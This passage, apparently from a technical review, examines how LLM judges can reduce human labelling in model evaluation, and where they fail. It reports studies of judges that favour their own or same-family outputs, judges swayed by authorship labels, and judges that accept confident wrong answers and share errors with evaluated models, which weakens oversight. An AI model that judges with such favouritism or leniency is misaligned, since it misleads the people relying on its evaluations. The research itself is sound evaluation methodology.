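Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling 1/(1 − ρ²) for models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the ceiling was below 2, often far below, for every evaluated model except Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than the judges. On MT-Bench, the open-ended benchmark from Zheng and colleagues' paper, the ceiling with GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. When Llama 3.1 405B graded MMLU answers with probabilities instead of pass/fail grades, the savings were consistently larger. They stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge.

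More recent judges don't seem to have changed this much for human preferences. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 predict which of two answers people would prefer. Its estimated J was 0.46 when Claude Opus 4 was compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.14 when it was compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. By the bound above, τ could be no more than about 1.9 in the first case and 1.2 in the other two. If Claude won half of the comparisons, τ would be about 1.3 and 1.02. These error rates are rough because each comes from only 40 to 50 labels. Across the paper's two judges, tuned PPI gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 points wide on average. With the same number of labels and no judge, the textbook formula gives intervals at most 24 to 26 points wide, so there is no sign that the judges reduced the number of labels needed.

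The most recent measurements are larger. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8-Max, which came out in August 2026. Each judge gave probabilities of a win, a tie or a loss for pairs of answers from three human-preference datasets. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. A linear correction with a fitted λ reduced the squared error to between 62% and 95% of its value without the judge, which corresponds to a τ of about 1.06 to 1.6. Fitting curves instead of lines did no better.

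Disagreement among human labellers probably accounts for part of this limit, because no judge can predict random disagreement.

### Tasks where checking is easier than answering

The limit of two does not apply if the judge agrees with people much more often than the model succeeds. Dorner and colleagues expect this for tasks where checking is substantially easier than answering, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge. They add that weaker models are still worth evaluating because many applications use them to save money. An evaluator can also make checking easier by giving the judge a reference solution, as Zheng and colleagues did with mathematics.

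Checking looks easier on the AttributedQA dataset, where a system has to answer a question and cite a supporting document, while the judge only has to decide whether the document supports the answer. Liu and colleagues used automatic scores for 19 such systems from 2022 to decide which answers people should label. This reduced the squared error by a factor of more than two for at least ten of the systems, and by almost three for one. Some of the gain may come from the weakness of these older systems rather than from the ease of checking. The ceiling 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies to any correction that uses only the scores, so an evaluator who hopes for a large saving has to show that the judge's correlation with people is high on the model being evaluated.

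### Stratified sampling

The results so far assume that the evaluator labels a simple random sample. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) instead divide the outputs into groups (strata) before labeling, for example by subject, difficulty or range of the judge's score. The evaluator labels a random sample from each stratum, applies PPI within it using a separate λ, and averages the results, weighting each stratum by its share of all outputs.

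Stratifying helps if the judge's errors differ between strata. The evaluator can set λ near zero where the judge is useless and higher where it is reliable. They can also divide the human labels among the strata, ideally in proportion to each stratum's share of the outputs times the standard deviation of y − λf within it.

The judge described earlier inflates scores by 20 points on hard questions, which are 30% of the total, and by 2 points on easy ones. Suppose it disagrees with people on 30% of the hard answers and 4% of the easy ones. With λ = 1 and a very large number of judged outputs, splitting the labels 30:70 between hard and easy questions reduces the variance by 6% compared with a simple random sample. Giving the hard questions 52% of the labels reduces it by 24%, so 200 labels give the same precision as about 263 from a simple random sample.

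Fisch and colleagues prove that when labels are allocated in proportion to stratum size, stratified PPI has no higher variance in large samples than ordinary PPI with the same λ. They formed ten strata from the judge's scores. On Seahorse, a dataset of multilingual summaries, 300 labels with the judge gave about the same precision as 600 without it. That judge was a model trained specifically to check whether a summary is faithful to its source. On AttributedQA, ordinary PPI narrowed the interval by about 20%. Stratified PPI narrowed it by up to 30%, which corresponds to a τ of about 2.

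Stratification recovers less when the judge is weaker than the model. Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 subjects of MMLU as strata and calculated the ceiling on τ in each, compared with stratified labelling without a judge. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the ceiling stayed below 2 in every subject. When the roles were reversed, it exceeded 2 in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama. A judge that is weaker overall could still be stronger in some subjects, but this seems to be rare.

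Liu and colleagues find that much of the benefit needs no PPI at all. They sorted the outputs into ten bins by judge score, labelled each bin in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human labels. The judge scores only decided which outputs people labelled. For the three preference collections, the squared error without these bins was larger by the following factors:

| Human preference data | Mistral Small 3.2 | Qwen3.8-Max |
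|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Chatbot Arena | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1.42 | 1.62 |

These factors are about the same as the savings from PPI on the same data, but using both methods saves little more than using one. After binning, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by at most 3.5% on the preference data and 5.3% on AttributedQA. Both methods rely on the judge's ability to separate good outputs from bad ones, so a low ρ limits them both.

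### Labelling where the judge is unsure

Active inference chooses the outputs to label one by one. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) propose prioritizing outputs where the predictive model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident. Inverse-probability weights keep the estimate unbiased, as in the earlier example of borderline replies. On survey, census and protein data, their method matched the precision of methods that fix the sample in advance, using far fewer labels.

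The gain depends on the judge being unsure about the answers it misjudges. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports Zrnic and Candès's finding that active inference can clearly outperform PPI with uniform sampling when uncertainty reflects the model's errors, but warns that uncertainty is hard to measure. Systematic errors are a particular problem because a judge deceived by polished wrong answers will often be confident about them, so people will rarely label those answers. When they do, each label has a large weight and adds a lot of variance.

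On AttributedQA, Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to divide labels among the ten bins, which reduced the error for one system and increased it for another. For the first system, people gave the same verdict on every answer in the five lowest-scoring bins, and moving labels out of those bins halved the squared error. For the second, the judge was almost certain that the answers in the top bin were supported, but people agreed on only 77% of them. The confidence rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5, and the squared error rose by 72%. When the researchers made the judges' probabilities more extreme, the error increased in 26 of 27 cases. On the preference data, allocating labels by confidence changed the error by between -7% and +4%.

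They also tested active inference itself against proportional labelling within the ten bins, with 250 labels per system. The standard version had a lower squared error than proportional labelling for 7 of the 19 systems. The robust version, which uses some of its labels to check where the scores are wrong, had a lower error than proportional labelling for only 4, although it beat its own uniform-sampling control for 18. An evaluator without earlier labels from similar outputs therefore has little reason to use a more elaborate method than proportional labelling within score bins.

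Lower error on individual systems does not guarantee a better choice between them. Allocating labels according to the judge's confidence reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of the simulated evaluations, compared with 99.1% for proportional labelling. With 100 labels per system, it chose the wrong system as best 14% of the time, compared with 10% for proportional labelling.

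## Experiments on judges that favour their own outputs

In the hypothetical example of models A and B, the judge overrated the model from its own family by ten points. Real bias of this kind is hard to measure, because a judge may choose its own answers when they are better, and may choose its own bad answers when it can't tell good answers from bad ones. Since 2024 researchers have added controls for both explanations, and the measured effect has shrunk but not disappeared.

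### Controlling for the quality of the answers

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied judges that compared summaries of news articles. They found that judges that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. But how often a judge picks its own text does not alone show favouritism, because that text may be better. If GPT-4 writes the better summary in 90% of comparisons with a smaller model, an accurate judge should pick GPT-4's summary 90% of the time, even if that judge is GPT-4.

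One remedy is to use questions whose answers a program can check. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. They argue that stronger models favour their own answers more, but that much of this preference is due to those answers being better.

For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge with a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the panel prefers that answer. If the panel's verdicts stand in for human labels, this score is the judge's bias on its own outputs, which is the average residual that PPI subtracts.

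Using the panel as a control can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the panel gave them 54.5%. Without the panel's figure, Qwen would have appeared to favour itself mildly, because Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%. Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. They recommend larger judges on this basis.

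Scores of two or three points are hard to tell from zero. Each comparison used 500 prompts, so the sampling error of a win rate is about two points, and the panel also makes mistakes. On 100 pairs of answers that people graded too, the stronger model's win rate was 66% according to the panel and 63% according to the people, but they agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The panel may also favour Gemma 2, one of the models tested, because Google develops both Gemma and Gemini.

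### Controlling for the skill of the judge

The smallest Qwen model could have scored 41.7 points without any self-preference. Suppose a model truly wins 8% of comparisons against a much better rival but, as a judge, can't tell the answers apart and votes at random. It will give itself a win rate of 50% and a DBG score of 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by showing the judge an equally bad answer that it did not write. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than that of a reference model. On tasks with checkable answers, this means that the judge's answer was wrong and the reference answer was right. The judge compares the two, and the researchers record the probability, s, that it votes for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with an inferior answer from another model, called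 a proxy, and record the probability again. The difference for question x is:

Δ(x) = s(own inferior answer against reference) − s(proxy's inferior answer against reference)

The test statistic is the average of Δ divided by its standard error, as in a paired t-test. The null hypothesis is that the average is zero or less, so the test detects self-preference only if the judge votes for its own inferior answers significantly more often than for other models' inferior answers. When several proxies failed on the same question, the researchers averaged over them. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders.

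The study covers 16 models, mostly Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models from 2024, and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Four of its nine datasets have checkable answers: MATH-500 (mathematics), MBPP-Plus (Python programming), MMLU and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The other five cover general instructions (AlpacaEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), translation from German, and news summaries (two datasets). For these five, other AI models decided which answer was better. The results below show how widely the judges differed. The proxy column is the first column minus the reported difference.

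| Judge and dataset | Votes for own inferior answer | Votes for proxy's inferior answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model voted for inferior answers half the time, whoever had written them. The larger Qwen made fewer mistakes, but more of them favoured itself. On MMLU, the difference rose steadily with the size of the Qwen judge, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 points at 72 billion. This seems to contradict the finding that larger judges have lower DBG scores, but the two measures count different things. With θ for the judge's true win rate, Roytburg and colleagues show that:

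bias on own outputs = (1 − θ) × votes for own inferior answers − θ × votes against own better answers

Suppose a judge's own answer is truly better in 60% of comparisons. The judge votes for its answer in 22% of the cases where it is worse, and against it in 11% of the cases where it is better. These two kinds of error partly cancel, so its bias is only 0.4 × 22 − 0.6 × 11 = 2.2 points. A judge can therefore have a small DBG score and still favour its own worse answers over better ones from other models.

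### What the headline figures count

In their introduction, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, which leaves about a tenth of it unexplained, and their detailed results fit this account. The same figure is ambiguous in the abstract, where they write that 51% of the earlier findings remain significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". That could be read as meaning that most of the effect survives.

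The 51% is the share of results in which the difference is significantly above zero. The paper lists 54 combinations of judge and dataset, and 28 of them, or 52%, meet this condition. The 89.6% is the plain average of the reductions from subtracting the proxy rate, taken over the 50 combinations that do not involve news summaries. Over all 54, the average is about 93%. On MMLU, for example, the subtraction lowers Llama 3.3 70B's figure from 65.4% to 23.3 points, a reduction of 64%.

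An average reduction of 90% makes self-preference look smaller than it is. The starting figure counts every vote for an inferior answer, including guesses, so a judge that guesses often will show a large reduction even if it also favours itself. Judges that are harsher on themselves than on others have reductions above 100%, which raise the average. In the 28 significant combinations, judges voted for their own inferior answers about ten percentage points more often than for the proxies' inferior answers, and about a quarter of the starting figure remained. Selecting only significant results probably inflates these averages somewhat.

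Some of the other 26 combinations have too few examples to support a conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers on MATH-500 by 9.4 points, but there were only 29 of these answers, and the result just missed significance (p = 0.051).

The test also depends on the proxy's answer being as bad as the judge's. Across judges and datasets, the judge's win rate correlates at 0.85 with the average win rate of its proxies, which suggests that the match is reasonable overall. The match is less certain for individual judges. When the researchers required the proxy to give the same wrong final answer as the judge, the estimate for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over mathematics, programming and MMLU, rose from 4 to 13 points, while the one for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 13 to 8. On news summaries, GPT-4's proxies were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. Their losing summaries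 may have been better than GPT-4's, which would explain why GPT-4 seemed to disfavour itself.

### Judges that disfavour themselves

More recent models also differ in whether they favour or disfavour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of its own answer and an equally good one, shown in both orders. To calculate a model's bias score, the researchers took the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

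LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −23 points. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly disfavoured themselves, and three did neither. Several models that were good at spotting a clearly better answer still favoured their own answers.

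Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but it does not seem to. Any pair of other models' answers can enter the baseline with either answer as the designated one, so the baseline's expected value is half the rate at which the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes, whatever its preferences. If LongCat writes long answers and favours long answers from any model, its bias score will be positive even if it does not favour its own answers for being its own.

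*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a cue by having models choose story elements instead of writing text. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then graded the 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. The models' choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

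Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After controls for selection quality and judge severity, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them also found no significant average effect, but the judges differed widely, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point. The average can therefore be near zero even when some judges overrate their own selections and others underrate theirs.

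### Models from the same family

An evaluator who avoids using a model to judge its own outputs may still use a judge from the same model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge graded its own outputs.

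The obvious measure is how much better a judge scores its own family than the other families. By this measure, Qwen favoured its family by 16 points and Yi did not favour its family at all, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The researchers instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge:

family preference = own family judge's score for the answers − average score from the other three judges

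The true quality of the answers is the same in both terms, so it cancels, and the estimate needs no human labels.

| Family of the answers | Score from own family's judge | Average score from other judges | Family preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The overall figure was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. A repeat with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6 points, although the results for Qwen and Llama were not significant on their own.

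This design shows that judges disagree along family lines, but it can't show which judge is right. Unsteady judging could also produce some of the effect. The judges changed their verdict in 55% of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers scored those pairs as ties, which pulls all scores towards 50%. This may be part of the reason Yi's own judge scored Yi's weak answers at 49.7%. Gemma's result is harder to explain this way, because its judge was the least steady of the four, yet it put Gemma's answers above 50% while the others put them below.

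Familiar wording may account for much of the preference. Words in answers from a judge's own model family were, on average, about twice as predictable to the judge as those in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the coefficient for family fell by 61%. They caution that this doesn't show that familiarity causes the preference, since the same training could make a judge both better at predicting a style and more likely to score it highly.

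Shared training data can create a similar link between models from different developers. Developers often train a model (the student) on text generated by a stronger one (the teacher), which may later judge the student's answers. The student has learned to write like its teacher, so a teacher that favours its own style will also favour its student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this bias preference leakage, in a paper of that name. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training two different types of model on the same dataset reduced the self-preference of both, presumably because their answers became more alike. Awuni and colleagues' design could measure leakage directly if students of several teachers replaced the model families and the teachers served as judges.

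### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

In the experiments so far, the judge could only infer authorship from the answer. Chae and colleagues also tested the effect of stating authorship in the prompt. For each judge, they paired one of its own selections of story elements with another model's selection that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. The judge then graded every selection both when it was described as the judge's "own selection" and when it was described as that of "another language model".

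The label affected the score whether or not it was true. Selections that the prompt attributed to the judge scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale than the same selections with the other label, while the real author made a difference of only 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them under the "own" label. In a replication with 90 research proposals, the "own" label added 0.20 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale but reduced the feasibility score by 0.12.

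This matters when a system asks a model to review and improve "your previous answer". To correct such scores, an evaluator needs the judge to grade the human-labelled sample with the same wording. If the judge grades that sample without being told whose answers they are, the residuals won't include the effect of calling the answer the judge's own.

### How much self-preference is real

The studies' detailed results disagree less than their headline findings. Roytburg and colleagues refute the claim that a judge's votes for its own bad answers are mostly favouritism, but they also find a gap of more than 15 points for several large judges. Chae and colleagues find no average effect across their ten models on one unusual task, but large differences between judges. Together, the results suggest that some judges substantially favour their own outputs, others disfavour them, and neither a judge's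 size nor its skill reliably predicts which it will do.

A judge might favour its own outputs because it recognises them or because it favours the style it writes in, and the test with proxy answers can't distinguish the two. Style seems more likely. Predictable wording accounts for much of the statistical association with model family, and the average effect disappeared on a task without any prose. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of the Llama 3.1 8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The experiment with authorship labels shows that telling judges an answer is theirs affects their judgements, but it doesn't show that they recognise their own answers without being told.

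### Attempts to reduce it

Changing the instructions reduces self-preference in some judges. Yang and colleagues asked four judges with strong self-preference to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority as the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, though more than half of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly. Roytburg and colleagues also got mixed results from written reasoning. With their control in place, self-preference on MMLU was lower for all five judges tested when they wrote out their reasoning, but on MATH-500 it rose from 9 to 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −3 to 18 for Qwen2.5-14B. These comparisons are rough because the tests with and without reasoning had different numbers of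 wrong answers.

Another approach is to combine judges from different developers. If a model overrates itself by 30 points and nine other judges grade it without bias, the average of all ten is only three points too high. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, use such an average to adjust each judge. They start from Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins a comparison and fall when it loses, and change more when the result is unexpected. A small neural network takes the two answers and the judge's own answer to the same prompt as input, then sets how far the ratings move and replaces the judge's verdict with a probability. The researchers trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average ratings of ten judges, without any human labels.

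They tested it on 100 new prompts for which they had human labels:

| Method | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, single judges | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA, single judges | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Average of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

The simple average did best, so an evaluator who can run all ten judges has no evident reason to add UDA. UDA might still help someone who can run only one judge at a time. The third row gives a reason to be cautious about treating consensus as the goal. Without the judge's own answer as an input, the judges agreed with one another most closely but agreed with people less than they had before any adjustment.

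These correlations cover only ten evaluated models, and averaging across judges does not remove errors they share. Three of the ten judges were versions of GLM-4, so averaging would reduce a preference for that family much less than one model's preference for itself. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel shared a model family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of pairwise verdicts differed from those of a panel that balanced the four families.

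### Correcting a score and choosing a judge

PPI needs only the average residual on each model's outputs, so the correction is the same whether the judge recognised its own work, liked the style or guessed on questions it couldn't answer. Measures that isolate self-preference are the wrong thing to subtract. In the example with a true win rate of 60%, the judge's bias was 2.2 points. If the same judge voted for other models' inferior answers 10% of the time, the test by Roytburg and colleagues would give a difference of 12 points, because it leaves out the better answers that the judge voted against. An evaluator who subtracted 12 points would underestimate the model's win rate by almost ten points.

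Measures to reduce self-preference change the residuals by different amounts for different judges, so the evaluator has to measure the residuals again after applying them. This requires no new human labels, because people graded the answers rather than the judge. The evaluator only has to run the new judge or prompt on the labelled sample.

The cause matters when choosing a judge because the remedies differ. If a weak judge is guessing, replacing it with an equally weak one from another family achieves little, but a stronger judge or a reference solution may help. If a capable judge favours its own style, an equally capable judge from another family may be enough. Raw rates can be misleading. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B voted for its own wrong answers 50% of the time, the highest rate among the eleven judges, while Qwen2.5-72B did so 26% of the time. After the control for judging skill,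 Qwen2.5-3B showed no self-preference and Qwen2.5-72B showed the most, at 10 points.

When there are human labels for every model, a judge that favours its own model family can still reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a neutral judge does, as in the earlier comparison of three judges that all agreed with people on 90% of answers.

Without human labels for every model, the evaluator can't correct for favouritism and has to avoid it as far as possible. To do so, the evaluator needs to find out which family each model belongs to and which models supplied its training data. The evaluator can then run judges from several families on the same answers to check whether any judge gives related models higher scores than the other judges do.

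## Experiments on judges facing hard questions

Judges from different families can still make the same mistakes on questions that are hard for all of them. A judge with no reference solution has to work out the right answer itself. If it can't, it may go by how the answer reads and accept confident, well-written mistakes. Otherwise it has to rely on its own attempt, and if that is wrong, it will accept answers that repeat the mistake and reject right ones. Most models succeed on easy questions, so the difference between a strong model and a weak one comes mainly from the hard questions, where the judge is least reliable.

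### JudgeBench

To build *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o, a strong model, answer each candidate question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. This gave 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Answer keys and automatic checks decided which answer was right. GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, so differences in style gave the judge little help.

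Each judge saw each pair in both orders and got no credit if its two verdicts contradicted each other. GPT-4o chose correctly in 56.6% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 64.3% when prompted to write their own answers first. The best judge was o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. It scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting and 70.6% at its lowest.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than guessing, but the score expected from guessing depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that guesses at random separately for each order gets both orders right only a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's score would fit a judge that recognised the right answer in about a third of the pairs and guessed this way on the rest, or one that almost never recognised the right answer but kept to an arbitrary preference when the order changed.

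The researchers also had four models answer the questions themselves:

| Model | Solves, all questions | Judges, all pairs | Solves, programming | Judges, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the models judged answers about as accurately as they solved the problems themselves. They were worse at judging than solving in programming, while in mathematics GPT-4o was better at judging (75%) than solving (59%). Checking was therefore not generally easier than answering, and Dorner and colleagues prove that in this situation a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

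Another test suggests that a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve, which similar totals alone don't show. The researchers built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own right and wrong answers, using only questions that Claude answered inconsistently. On these pairs, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

Newer judges do much better on the original pairs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6% and GPT-5.4 81.2%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers asked for only one verdict per pair and excluded ties when calculating accuracy. GPT-4o scored 66.7% under these rules. The researchers also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may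 have lowered those models' scores.

The weaker judges became less consistent as the questions got harder. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict with the order of the answers in 8% of pairs on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. MT-Bench would not have revealed Llama's weakness, because Llama ranked fifth of the 21 judges there, after a correction for chance agreement, but second to last on JudgeBench.

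Hard questions may still be a problem for judges despite the score of 96%. The pairs are hard for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and judges released since then may have trained on some of the questions. Repeating the test for a current judge would require questions that current models answer inconsistently.

### Where current judges make their mistakes

A judge's errors can be concentrated in a small share of items even when its overall accuracy is high. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges with a basic prompt were right 96.6% of the time overall, but 61.8% of the time on items the paper classes as ambiguous. The error counts imply that these items made up about 8% of the gradings and 88% of the errors. In 83% of the errors on ambiguous items, the judge was too lenient. Adding long examples to the prompt raised accuracy on these items to 66.3%, while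 the amount of reasoning the judges did made almost no difference.

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, varied the difficulty directly. In their 3,808 synthetic office tasks, a model has to choose software functions, give them the right inputs and call them in the right order. The researchers reworded each request to make it vaguer but kept the correct sequence of calls the same. Six judges scored the outputs of five models on four aspects, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1, and a program calculated the true scores. Alignment is 100% minus the average absolute difference between the two. For the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, three of the judges had these results:

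| Judge | Easy, no reference | Hard, no reference | Easy, with reference | Hard, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.2% | 76.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 78.2% | 85.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 79.0% | 88.5% | 80.6% |

On hard tasks without a reference, the six judges were within about four points of each other for each evaluated model, whatever the judges' size. The paper describes a ceiling of 77–82% that more capable judges can't exceed, but its full results range from about 70% on outputs from the weakest model, SmolLM3-3B, to about 84% on those from Llama 3.3 70B.

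Part of this ceiling came from the instructions, which told judges to give full marks by default when they had no reference. A judge that gave every output full marks would have alignment equal to the evaluated model's average true score, so judges that find few errors will all have alignment close to that average. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, alignment rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but by no more than one point for the three stronger models.

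The wording of the question can also matter more than the judge's ability. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, GPT-6 Luna gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 84% of cases, and its ratings barely separated good explanations from bad ones. The probability that it rated a good explanation above a bad one was 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This probability was 0.97 when the prompt asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. The more specific question helped Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker judge, much less, raising the probability from 0.56 to 0.67.

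### Errors shared by the judge and the evaluated model

The damage done by a judge's own wrong answers depends on how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On HELM, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

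Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key may also raise measured agreement, because good models that agree on the right option will count as making the same error. Even so, some pairs of models make the same errors much more often than others. On HELM, agreement on wrong answers rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, but by only 2 points if both models had the same developer. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer or an architecture mattered more than accuracy.

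Kim and colleagues then used the answers of leading models as answer keys for the others. Each model used as a judge in this way overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones. This bias can make a weaker judge reverse the ranking of two stronger models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read written answers. Nine judges graded 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions without a reference. To measure how alike a judge and a model were, the researchers gave both the same questions in multiple-choice form and calculated:

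similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. If two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions, they would both be right on 36% and choose the same wrong option on 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or 5%, so their expected agreement is 41%. If they actually agree on 65%, their similarity is 0.40. The published measure uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of only their final choices.

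The judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5-7B got 41% of the questions right in the multiple-choice test and Llama got 51%. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because a good model will resemble a good judge. Controlling for the model's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity was calculated from multiple-choice answers, so writing style can't raise it, but models from the same family probably share both style and mistakes.

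Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges can reduce mistakes. If nine judges each err on 40% of hard answers, a majority vote errs on 27% when their errors are independent, but still on 40% when they always err together. Verma and colleagues found that a panel of all six judges had an alignment of 79.5% on hard tasks without a reference, about the same as the best single judge's 79.8%.

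### Giving the judge a reference answer

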